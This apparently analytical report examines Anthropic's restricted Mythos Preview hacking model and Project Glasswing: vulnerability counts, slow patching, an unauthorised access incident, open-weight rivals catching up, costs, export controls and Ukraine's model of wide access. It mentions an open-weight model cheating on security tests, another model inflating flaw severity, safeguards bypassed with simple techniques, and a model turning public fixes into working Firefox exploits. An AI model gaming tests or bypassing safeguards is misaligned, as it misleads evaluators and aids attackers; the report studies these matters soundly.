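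The 129,000 figure comes from a survey that only some partners answered. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling it a likely undercount and expecting the true impact to be at least five times higher. That multiple is a guess about the partners who didn't reply, and they may have found less than those who did, since an organisation with good results has more reason to report them. The survey figure also counts flaws found and doesn't show how many the partners had repaired.

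Comparing these numbers can be misleading. Dividing the 629 patches by the 129,000 flaws, for example, would compare repairs in open-source projects with discoveries made by partners, mostly large organisations.

| Figure | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Serious flaws that partners found in about the first month | Anthropic, from its partners |
| At least 129,000 | Verified flaws of any severity that partners found, April to July | Survey answers from some partners |
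| 5,500 | Verified flaws from Anthropic's own open-source search, April to October | Anthropic |
| 37,966 | Possible open-source flaws, most of them unchecked | Anthropic's dashboard, November |
| 629 | Reported open-source flaws for which maintainers have released a patch | Anthropic's dashboard, November |
| 217 | Entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings | VulnCheck's count, November |

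Two days after announcing the total of 129,000, Anthropic (2026) launched a wider programme to help defenders and wrote of Glasswing that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk."

### Why one count of fixes is 217 and another 629

Critics have focused most on the lowest figure in the table. It comes from the ledger where Anthropic posts a hash for each finding it has reported or plans to report, and adds the details later. Patrick Garrity studies this ledger for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. In September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared 202 fixed entries with 26,153 findings. Two months later he updated the count in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings, but only 15 more entries had been fixed,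 for a total of 217, which looked to him like a staggering failure.

The count is accurate but a poor measure of repairs. The number of patched flaws on Anthropic's dashboard rose by 208 in roughly the same period, from 421 to 629. The ledger has been behind the dashboard from the beginning. In June, VulnCheck found 27 fixed entries in the ledger, when the dashboard already showed 97 patches. Garrity noticed the mismatch in September and wondered whether an AI system had helped compile the ledger without enough human review. The ledger may also be behind because Anthropic usually keeps details private for about 45 days after a patch appears, and may not record the fix there until then.

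In *Glasswing* (2026), Patrick Cornelißen, who runs a German website about AI, compared Garrity's figures with the dashboard. He found the individual numbers correct but disagreed with some of Garrity's conclusions. He also pointed out that neither the ledger nor the dashboard covers flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software. VulnCheck's article ends by advertising the company's products, which he thinks explains the sharp tone but doesn't make the numbers wrong. Cornelißen has an interest too, because he runs a small AI service that looks for flaws in open-source projects.

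Garrity also pointed to 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. The duplicates therefore show that Anthropic had counted many flaws twice, which is a fair criticism of its totals. Garrity took them as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic waited to report them, but they are weak evidence of that. He has better evidence of delay in 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. If other defenders can find the same flaws before Anthropic reports them, attackers may be able to as well.

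### Are the flaws real, and do they matter?

The 94.2% rate of real flaws covers only the findings that outside firms checked, about 17% of the total. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach the faulty code. So although the rate is a reasonable measure of whether the model invents bugs, it is a poor guide to how many useful repairs its reports will lead to.

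The model also tends to overrate the danger. Garrity looked at ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated for severity. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers' figure is not far below the 62.4% that the outside firms had confirmed in May. It would be sensible to cut totals based on the model's own ratings by at least a third.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has had a worse experience than the averages suggest. In May he received five findings from Mythos that were described as confirmed, and after hours of work his team was left with one low-severity flaw. In November he reported that Anthropic had sent him 45 more (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Of the 34 his team had published, it rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities,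 confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. The November reports came from a new service that passes findings on without an outside check, so the 94.2% figure does not cover them, although Garrity argues that they cast doubt on it. They do show how much work unchecked reports can create for a maintainer.

Garrity has traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, and attackers seem to have exploited only two of them so far. He regards this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warnings. The low number is hard to interpret, because attackers would also have little to exploit if defenders had used their early access to fix the flaws.

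In June, Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details. He called the programme a "fantastic PR move", found it odd that almost none of the flaws had patches, and thought there was something "fishy" in the data.

Anthropic has a good reason to withhold the details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them. The hashes it publishes in the meantime cannot show that a flaw is serious, and in November the ledger had entries for only 7,349 of the 37,966 findings. Anthropic could still publish the total number of flaws its partners have fixed, because that would not identify any of them.

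### Why repairs are slow

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Many reports were still within the usual 90-day disclosure period. Some maintainers had released fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic had to look for those fixes and had probably missed some. The people receiving the reports also already had more work than they could handle.

The first reason can't explain why so many of the flaws reported in the spring were still unpatched in November, because the 90 days had run out for all 1,596 of them by then. Even if all 629 patches were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have no known patch after more than five months. Some of those reports were probably duplicates or false alarms, since 1,129 of them had gone out unchecked, and some fixes may have gone unnoticed. The first reason may still partly explain the lack of patches for later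 reports. The number of reported flaws in the ledger more than doubled between September and November, which left many maintainers only a few weeks to respond.

The shortage of people is harder to dismiss. Maintainers were already getting large numbers of worthless bug reports written with AI, and several asked Anthropic to slow down to give them time to design patches. The average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw presumably leaves out flaws that have been waiting for months and are still unpatched. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because its team could not keep up with the number arriving from all sources.

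Anthropic also fell behind in checking its own findings. By early October it had more than 29,000 possible flaws and had reviewed about 6,000, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). That month it introduced OSS Scanner, which searches an open-source project's code for free if the maintainers sign up. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Unchecked reports reach maintainers sooner, and a project with enough staff may prefer them, but the maintainers, rather than Anthropic, must then sort real flaws from false ones.

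Mythos Preview can also write patches, and many partners use it for that. Someone who knows the software still has to review the patches, because a patch written by AI can introduce a new flaw. The original budget therefore looks lopsided, with up to $100 million for running the model and $4 million for the organisations that support open-source security.

Cornelißen's own service gives some idea of what slower reporting can achieve. It checks each flaw and sends the maintainer a demonstration they can repeat. By his count, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He attributes the fix rate to the checking, but the projects received an average of only eight reports each, so their maintainers also had much less to do than Stenberg did.

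### A public model and 2,100 patches

In the same May update, Anthropic described Claude Security, a product that lets business customers search their own code for flaws and suggests repairs. It ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that any customer could use. Claude Security's users had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while maintainers had patched a total of 97 of the open-source flaws since Anthropic began its search.

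The two groups were doing different jobs, so the difference in their results may not mean that wide access to a weaker model repairs more software than narrow access to a stronger one. A business that finds a flaw in its own code can assign an employee to fix it that day, without writing a report for strangers or waiting for them to answer. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to this. It did not say how many businesses took part or how serious the 2,100 flaws were, and a weaker model would probably have missed the flaws that were hardest to find. A flaw in one company's private code also usually affects fewer people than one in a library that thousands of products use.

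A fairer comparison would be with the Glasswing partners, who were also repairing their own code, but only Mozilla's total is available. The 2,100 patches do show that organisations outside the programme could use a model already on sale to repair many flaws. They also suggest that the speed of repair depends heavily on whether the people who find the flaws can fix them themselves.

### What nobody has measured

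Glasswing had no control group of similar organisations without the model, so nobody can tell how many of the same flaws the partners would have found and fixed anyway with older tools or public models. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large AI companies, complained in April that Anthropic had offered no comparison with existing automated security tools. She added that withholding the model prevented independent experts from making one. Mozilla's two Firefox versions come closest to such a comparison, but they cover only one program and one earlier model.

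Anthropic may already have what it needs for a better test of whether early access got software fixed. About 50 organisations got the model in April and about 150 more from June, so the second group could serve as a rough control for about two months. If both groups disclosed how many serious flaws they fixed each month from January onward, outsiders could see whether repairs rose in the first group before they rose in the second. The groups differ in size and industry, and the second may have been preparing before it got the model, but the comparison would still be better evidence than any total published so far.

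Data on installation are missing too. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. The gap between release and installation probably varies a great deal by product. Firefox normally updates itself, so most of its users were probably protected soon after Mozilla released its 271 fixes. The wolfSSL patch may never reach some devices because it depends on device makers to pass it on.

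## How long can restricted access stay restricted?

Restricting Mythos Preview gave the chosen defenders a lead of roughly five to seven months over people who use open-weight models. A head start can end in three ways: outsiders get into the restricted model, another developer builds an equally capable one, or open-weight models catch up. All three happened, or nearly happened, to Mythos Preview within seven months of its announcement. They differ widely in the damage they do, because a few intruders on a company's servers are a much smaller problem than a model anyone can download.

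### Unauthorised use from the first day

A handful of people in a private Discord chat group reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced it. They were still using it about two weeks later, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which relies on reporting by Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic told Bloomberg it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems.

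Anthropic could cut off the intruders' access because they had no copy of the weights, but a developer has to detect intruders before it can remove them.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies could use the model, and said that each company Anthropic added made a leak more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 organisations each give 100 people access, and each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak is then 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000, or about 63%. With 200 organisations, roughly the size of Glasswing after June, it is about 98%. Contractors who aren't on any list of partners further increase the number of people with access.

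Better security at each partner lowers the risk per person, and Anthropic required the organisations that joined in June to meet its security standards. But to keep the chance of a leak at 63% with four times as many people, each person's risk would have to fall to a quarter of what it was. A developer that gives more people access so that more software gets repaired therefore has to accept a higher risk of a leak or pay for tighter control.

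Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, because the incident shows only that a capable intelligence service might have succeeded. The incident also differs from the leak in the break-even example, which assumed that every attacker got the model. Access by a few curious people who attacked nobody would have shortened defenders' head start only a little.

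### Rivals with closed models

OpenAI came close to matching Mythos Preview within weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A model starts inside the network and must complete a 32-step attack across about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

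*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that by late July, four publicly available closed models had completed the test, the best of them in six or seven attempts out of ten. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the US government's counterpart to AISI. On this one test, then, publicly available models matched Mythos Preview less than four months after Anthropic restricted access to it.

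The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most the models could do, but paying customers get them with safeguards on. A rival's closed model therefore doesn't end a head start if its safeguards hold. But once several companies sell such models, attackers can look for the one with the weakest safeguards, and the first company's caution doesn't protect anyone from the other companies' models.

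### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between the release of an open-weight model and that of a closed model with about the same score. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, did this for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short security tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On simulated networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI gave less weight to the second result because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall on a long attack because it lacks planning ability rather than hacking skill.

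CAISI (2026) rated the same model as equal to a closed model from February in hacking and to one from December 2025 in overall ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates of the general lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch's index of security tests to assess the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, the successor Z.ai announced in August.

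| Source | Date of estimate | Ability | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| AISI | Models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
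| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The measured lag between open and closed models depends a good deal on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the general lag at four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers may have tuned their open models to the public tests, or the questions may have ended up in the training data. AISI largely uses its own test materials, so its figures are harder to inflate. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to draw out their best performance.

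All these figures measure the lag from a closed model's release, including release to a few partners. Developers finish models before releasing them, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing systems than these figures show.

### Has an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview?

In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was clearly behind the best American models. It completed "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI also gave it 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The leading models turned an average of 20 of these flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any program, while Kimi K3 produced no such exploits.

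GLM-5.3 is a disputed case. Z.ai said on 14 August that it had trained the model specifically to find flaws. In the company's own tests, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at building exploits, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On 29 September, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) declared the head start over, writing in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Barry's estimate of six or seven months points to an earlier level, that of January or February, when Mythos Preview was not yet available to anyone outside Anthropic.

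Barry and Anthropic may both be right, because Barry's index averages over many kinds of task, while Anthropic was writing only about building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic has an interest in making Z.ai, a competitor, look reckless, but not in admitting that its own head start had ended. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but broke the rules on other tests. Such cheating can make a model's scores overstate its skill.

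The strongest evidence for a match came in December. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the institute compared Moonshot's newest model with the restricted model that Anthropic released in June. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results for three new simulated networks:

| Network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5, safeguards off |
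|---|---|---|
| Small company with standard protections; the model starts inside | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 |
| Similar, but the model starts outside without a password and the machines have their patches | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; came within two steps of the end |
| Well-secured network with no known way in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

A difference of one success in ten attempts could easily be luck, so the results support no claim stronger than "comparable". Nobody was defending the networks, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill that worried Anthropic most in April. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting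 real flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3, but still puts it behind the best closed models.

An open-weight model has therefore very probably matched Mythos Preview at attacking networks, since Mythos 5 is the newer model. It is less certain that one has matched it at building exploits. If Anthropic's judgment of GLM-5.3 is right, the head start ended in late August, less than five months after it began. If it ended with the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, it lasted seven months. Even then, most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers had no known patch.

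Open-weight models may close the next gap about as quickly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into the well-secured network in every run they completed. If the lag stays between four and seven months, counting from Astra's general release in September, open-weight models would reach that level between January and April 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

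### Can the makers of open models hold anything back?

Z.ai and Moonshot both tried restricting access. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Patching one serious flaw takes about two weeks on average, so the delay could help with only a small part of the patching needed.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. A version trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5% of Moonshot's exploit tasks, and the filtering lowered the public model's score by fewer than ten percentage points. Moonshot found that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could have switched to that model. Kimi K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks.

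GLM-5.3's safeguards are weak. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would not have helped for long, because its weights are public.

### Could smaller models find the same flaws all along?

Critics of the restriction said in April that it protected nothing, because small public models could already find the flaws Anthropic had publicised. The best-known evidence came from AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It gave eight models the code containing one of Mythos Preview's showcase discoveries, a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight recognised the flaw, including some small enough to run very cheaply.

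But AISLE had first cut out the relevant code, and recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. A test like this also needs passages without flaws, since a model that flagged every passage would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A small model that always spots the flaw but wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions would raise about 500 false alarms along with the real one.

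The critics' argument still has some force, because a cheap model can read all 10,000 functions, and a second program can try to trigger each reported flaw and discard those it cannot trigger. AISLE argued that the system built around a model matters more than the model. If so, a skilled team with small models could have found some of these flaws before April. Restricting access is most likely to stop attackers who could not build such a system, because Mythos Preview would have spared them much of that work. Mozilla's results with two Claude models also suggest that the model matters.

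A security fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Mozilla publishes its security fixes in Firefox's public code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes to produce working exploits against six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. A user who merely opened a malicious page could have had passwords and files stolen.

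That result complicates the argument for restricting access to give defenders a head start. Defenders with a restricted model produce more fixes, many of them in public code, and attackers with weaker models can use each public fix as a clue to the flaw until users install it. Finding flaws faster may therefore help some attackers unless the gap between publication and installation also shrinks. Mozilla could narrow that gap without AI by publishing each fix closer to the day the update ships.

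### What falling costs do to a head start

A free model is of little use to a criminal who cannot afford to run it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that costs $10,000 in computing when the first capable model appears would cost about $2,800 six months later and $770 after a year.

Individual cases differ widely from the average. In Epoch's example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall. The average rate of 13-fold a year would give a fall of about 47-fold over 18 months.

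AISI found similar variation in hacking. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2, four months newer, cost $6.12. That 2.5-fold drop is close to what Epoch's rate predicts. But the price fell about 45-fold from Claude Opus 4.5, at $12.50, to DeepSeek's V4-Pro, five months newer, at $0.28. These are advertised prices, which a company may set below its costs to win customers.

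In the December tests, a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, but an attacker would also have to pay for failed attempts. On the network where the model succeeded once in ten attempts, a success would cost about $420 if the failures cost about the same, which is still far less than a skilled intruder's wages.

The head start that restricted access gives defenders ends at different times for different attackers. A state can afford to run the first open-weight model that is good enough, while small-time criminals may have to wait some months for the price to fall. Falling prices also help defenders, but less than they help attackers if defenders are short of people to check and repair flaws, as the maintainers in Glasswing were. An attacker needs only one working exploit and can have a computer try thousands. Cheaper models will help defenders as much only if they also make it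 cheaper to review and install repairs.

### What export controls can and cannot do

A government can require a licence to send a model's unpublished weights abroad. The Biden administration issued such a rule for the most powerful closed models in January 2025, exempting published weights. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. A government can also try to treat a foreigner's use of a model on American servers as an export, as the Commerce Department did in its June order against Anthropic.

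A licence requirement can't restrict access to a model once its weights are public. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, the places that a model or its ingredients must pass through.

The United States cannot stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model. It can try to control what goes into the model, mainly advanced chips and the answers of American models, which a rival can use as training material (a practice called distillation). US officials allege that both controls have already failed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on Fable's answers and of having access to banned Nvidia chips, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Even imperfect controls may slow a developer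 by making chips scarcer and more expensive, and a delay of a few months matters when the whole head start lasts five to seven months.

In August, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. A ban on publishing powerful weights would bind American developers but not the Chinese developers who make the leading open-weight models. Criminals would ignore a ban on using those Chinese models, even if American businesses obeyed it.

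### Does slowing American releases help Chinese developers?

Opponents of restriction argue that it helps China more than it hinders criminals. The geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor warned in *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (June 2026) that limits on releasing and exporting American models threatened to slow innovation and could give Chinese rivals the advantage in both developing competing models and selling them abroad. On this view, the United States would end up with a smaller lead, and the rest of the world with models that have weaker safeguards.

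Defenders of restriction reply that a company can delay a release without delaying its research. It can keep training new models and use the unreleased one to help build the next. But sales pay for computing power, and customers find faults that testers miss, so a long delay would probably slow development somewhat. A delay of a few weeks, as with GPT-5.6, should matter far less than having no plan for a general release, as with Mythos Preview.

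Withholding a model may even slow rivals, because they cannot copy answers they never see. Kimi K3 did well on general tests but scored 32% on a benchmark of exploit writing, against 76% for the leading American models. The Decoder suggests a lack of answers to copy as one explanation. Anthropic's classifiers block the most dangerous hacking requests, so a developer copying Claude's answers would have collected plenty of ordinary code but few exploits.

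If that explanation is right, the protection did not last long. Three months later, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved well over twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own exploit test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* attributes the gains to much more computing power for the later stages of training. Z.ai had likewise let GLM-5.3 practise security tasks in controlled environments. Such practice needs a computer that can check whether an attack worked, but it doesn't need answers from an American model.

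AISI judged in December 2026 that the lag between American and Chinese models had broadly held, with Kimi K3.1 Pro about four and a half months behind Mythos 5. If American restrictions were helping Chinese developers catch up, the lag should have shrunk in the second half of the year. It had narrowed earlier, from a range of six to ten months to a range of four to seven, but the restrictions can explain little of that change because the July estimate used models released by the end of June. Six months of data cannot rule out a slower effect. The lag also measures ability, not foreign sales, and customers abroad who cannot buy the American model may choose a Chinese one.

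## What is the case for wide access, and does Ukraine's army support it?

Ukraine's wartime practice supports giving AI tools to many vetted defenders under known rules, but it is poor evidence for selling the strongest models to anyone who wants them. The army lets hundreds of units choose their own drones and shares its findings on Russian weapons with hundreds of companies, but it screens those companies and keeps its most valuable data on its own servers. The head of a Washington think tank brought Ukraine into the American debate in July 2026, when he cited it to argue against the US system of trusted partners. His argument builds on an older, more general case for wide access.

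### Why many users may do better than a few chosen ones

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner can gather everything people know about their own circumstances. An AI developer deciding who should have access to a model faces the same problem. A technician at a water company may know which pump controller is risky to restart, while Anthropic does not. But the developer knows more than its customers about how the model could help an attacker. Local knowledge is therefore a better reason to let people decide how to use a model than to let them decide whether it is safe to release.

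Giving more people access makes a leak more likely, but by the same arithmetic it also makes it more likely that at least one defender will find a given flaw. Suppose 50 expert organisations each have a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If 5,000 less skilled organisations each have a 0.1% chance, the figure is 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. These figures assume that the organisations search independently, and those running the same model on the same code would often miss the same flaws. But the larger group would also search code that the 50 experts never look at, and it would keep working if an attacker disabled a few of its members.

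Wide use also brings feedback. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, gives a military example. Some F-16 fighter jets run on Kubernetes, open-source software for managing programs, which companies and members of the public constantly test and update. The comparison with AI is closest for open models, because customers of a closed model can't repair a fault themselves, as Kubernetes users can, and have to wait for the developer to fix it after they report it.

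Supporters of wide access still have to weigh these benefits against what attackers gain. Suppose a share q of new users are attackers. Each defender prevents harm worth b, and each attacker does extra harm worth h, beyond what existing tools already allow. Widening access then does more good than harm if

(1 − q) × b > q × h

If one user in every 10,000 is an attacker and each defender gains $1,000 (both figures are invented), wider access is worthwhile as long as the average attacker does less than about $10 million of extra harm. Checks that kept out nine attackers in ten would raise that limit to about $100 million, provided they turned away few defenders. Once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere, the extra harm falls towards zero and wide access becomes much easier to justify.

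### Bostrom on openness now and later

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, separated the short-term effects of openness from the long-term ones in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He treated openness as several choices about whether a developer shares its source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, and information about its systems' capabilities and its own goals.

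He expected more openness to be mostly good in the short term. One person's use of an AI method doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so secrecy and high prices shut out people who could have benefited at almost no cost.

His long-term worry was a race between developers. A developer that is a year ahead of its rivals can spend most of that year making a very advanced system safe and still finish first. If it publishes its code and research, its rivals may be only a month behind, and it would lose the lead if it took a precaution that requires three months. But openness could also keep one small group from controlling the technology.

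Bostrom thought that whether openness is good might depend on whose welfare counts. Openness would probably speed up AI, and people alive today may not live to see the benefits if they come late. For the far larger number of people who may live in the future, a few years' delay matters little compared with avoiding a disaster. He thought sharing safety techniques and goals looked good on either view.

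He was writing about sharing the means of building AI, so his warning applies mainly to published research and open weights. A company that sells access through its servers shares much less, although rivals can train their own models on its model's answers. His optimism about the short term is now less convincing, because models like Mythos Preview have made serious misuse a short-term risk.

### The argument from Ukraine

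Eli Lehrer is president and co-founder of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government. In *What Ukraine’s Battlefield Openness Can Teach Washington About AI Access* (2026), which the website Techdirt carried on 31 July, he draws three lessons from the war: capability does the most good when many people have it, a defence holds when it has no single point of failure, and knowledge about threats should be shared by rule, not by favour. He argues that the US executive order contradicts all three by promising early access to "trusted partners" that it never defines.

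Lehrer called the Ukrainian combination "wide but rule-bound", a more modest claim than openness for all. He relied on three of the four arrangements below and did not mention the platform for battlefield data.

| Arrangement | Who can use it | What the government controls |
|---|---|---|
| ePoints, which rewards units for results | Ukraine's own combat units | The value of each target, and whether a claim counts |
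| Online marketplaces for weapons | Combat units, with points or an allotted budget | Contracts, payment and delivery |
| TrophyLab, on captured Russian weapons | Ukrainian bodies and companies, and those of partner states, after screening | Admission, samples and continued access |
| Battlefield-data platform | Ukrainian companies and foreign partners that the ministry accepts | The data itself, which never leaves the platform |

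### How a drone unit earns its equipment

The points system began as a pilot in August 2024, according to Shevko (2025), in *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified*. Its official name is Army of Drones Bonus, and most people call it ePoints. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* and BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* describe how it works:

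1. A crew hits a target and films it. Usually it needs one video from the attacking drone and another from a second drone that shows the result.
2. The unit uploads the videos to Delta, the system that Ukrainian forces use to share information about the battlefield.
3. Analysts in Kyiv check each claim, decide whether the crew damaged or destroyed the target, and award points.
4. The unit spends its points on Brave1 Market, a website with more than 800 products, and orders directly from the manufacturer.
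5. The state pays and arranges delivery.

Petrov reports in *Brave1 details evolving “ePoints” systems for decentralised procurement* that units earn 40 points for destroying a tank, 20 for immobilising one and 12 for killing or wounding a soldier. Capturing a soldier earns far more than killing one, because Ukraine can exchange prisoners. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, evacuations and sending robots instead of people on supply runs.

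Officials change the point values as the war changes. A Russian infantryman was worth two or three points at first. The value rose to six and then 12 as Russia pulled its vehicles back from the front and sent small groups forward on foot. Raising a reward lets commanders redirect hundreds of units without giving each a new order.

More than 400 units had joined by mid-2026. In less than a year they had used points to order 33 billion hryvnias' worth of equipment (roughly $750 million), including over 500,000 drones. The ministry also learns which products work in combat and uses this when deciding what to buy centrally.

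### The marketplace behind the points

DOT-Chain Defence, the system that handles payment and delivery, is also a marketplace where units can spend money from the state budget. In its first two weeks in 2025, units placed 43 orders for almost 7,000 drones. The first of these arrived in under two weeks, more than four times faster than through standard procurement, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *The Ukrainian military received the first thousand drones*. A later ministry report, *Nearly half a million UAVs and other equipment delivered to the military*, put the average delivery time at nine days and the number of participating manufacturers at more than 200.

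After a year, the marketplace had shipped more than 1.2 million drones and other systems, and units could choose from 1,181 products by 300 Ukrainian makers, according to Euromaidan Press' *1.2 million weapons in a year*. Some drones, ground robots and jamming equipment reached units within 24 hours, though deliveries typically took longer.

Soldiers had some trouble with the system at first. In June 2025 Captain Oksana Rubanyak, who commands a company of attack drones, told Shevko that her unit had been waiting since January for drones it had earned. The government connected the points directly to the marketplace that August. *Military units have ordered drones worth over UAH 1 billion* (2025), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation, then gave an average delivery time of ten days, but only about a quarter of the orders by value had arrived. The average leaves out orders still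 on their way, so it makes delivery look faster than it is. Even so, the figures suggest an improvement on a wait of several months.

Suppliers take much of the early risk. CSIS's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* explains that private companies pay for the design of a new drone until they have a working prototype, and the army gets involved only after that. Units then try the product and tell the maker what to fix. Scott Boston of RAND, an American research organisation, says that the units' purchases also show officials and companies which equipment soldiers want. The US government has since set up a drone marketplace modelled on Ukraine's.

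Central supply continued alongside all of this. In the first four months of 2026, units used points to order equipment worth 14 billion hryvnias (about $320 million at 44 hryvnias to the dollar), according to Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment were supplied* (2026). Ukraine contracted for about $8 billion of drones in the first half of the year. If units kept ordering at the same pace through June, the equipment they ordered with points was worth about 6% of that sum. Units also have budgets for equipment they choose, but the ministry describes the whole marketplace as an addition to centralised supply.

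### TrophyLab and the study of captured weapons

Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran the points system as digital minister and later became defence minister, announced TrophyLab on 19 June 2026 (Hubina, 2026, *Ukraine launches TrophyLab platform to open access to Russian weapons technologies*). TrophyLab is an online catalogue of captured Russian equipment and research into how it works and where it is weak. Ukraine had given partners samples before, but *How Ukraine Turned Captured Russian Weapons Into a Global Research Platform “TrophyLab”* (Kabachynskyi) describes the earlier process as slower and less transparent.

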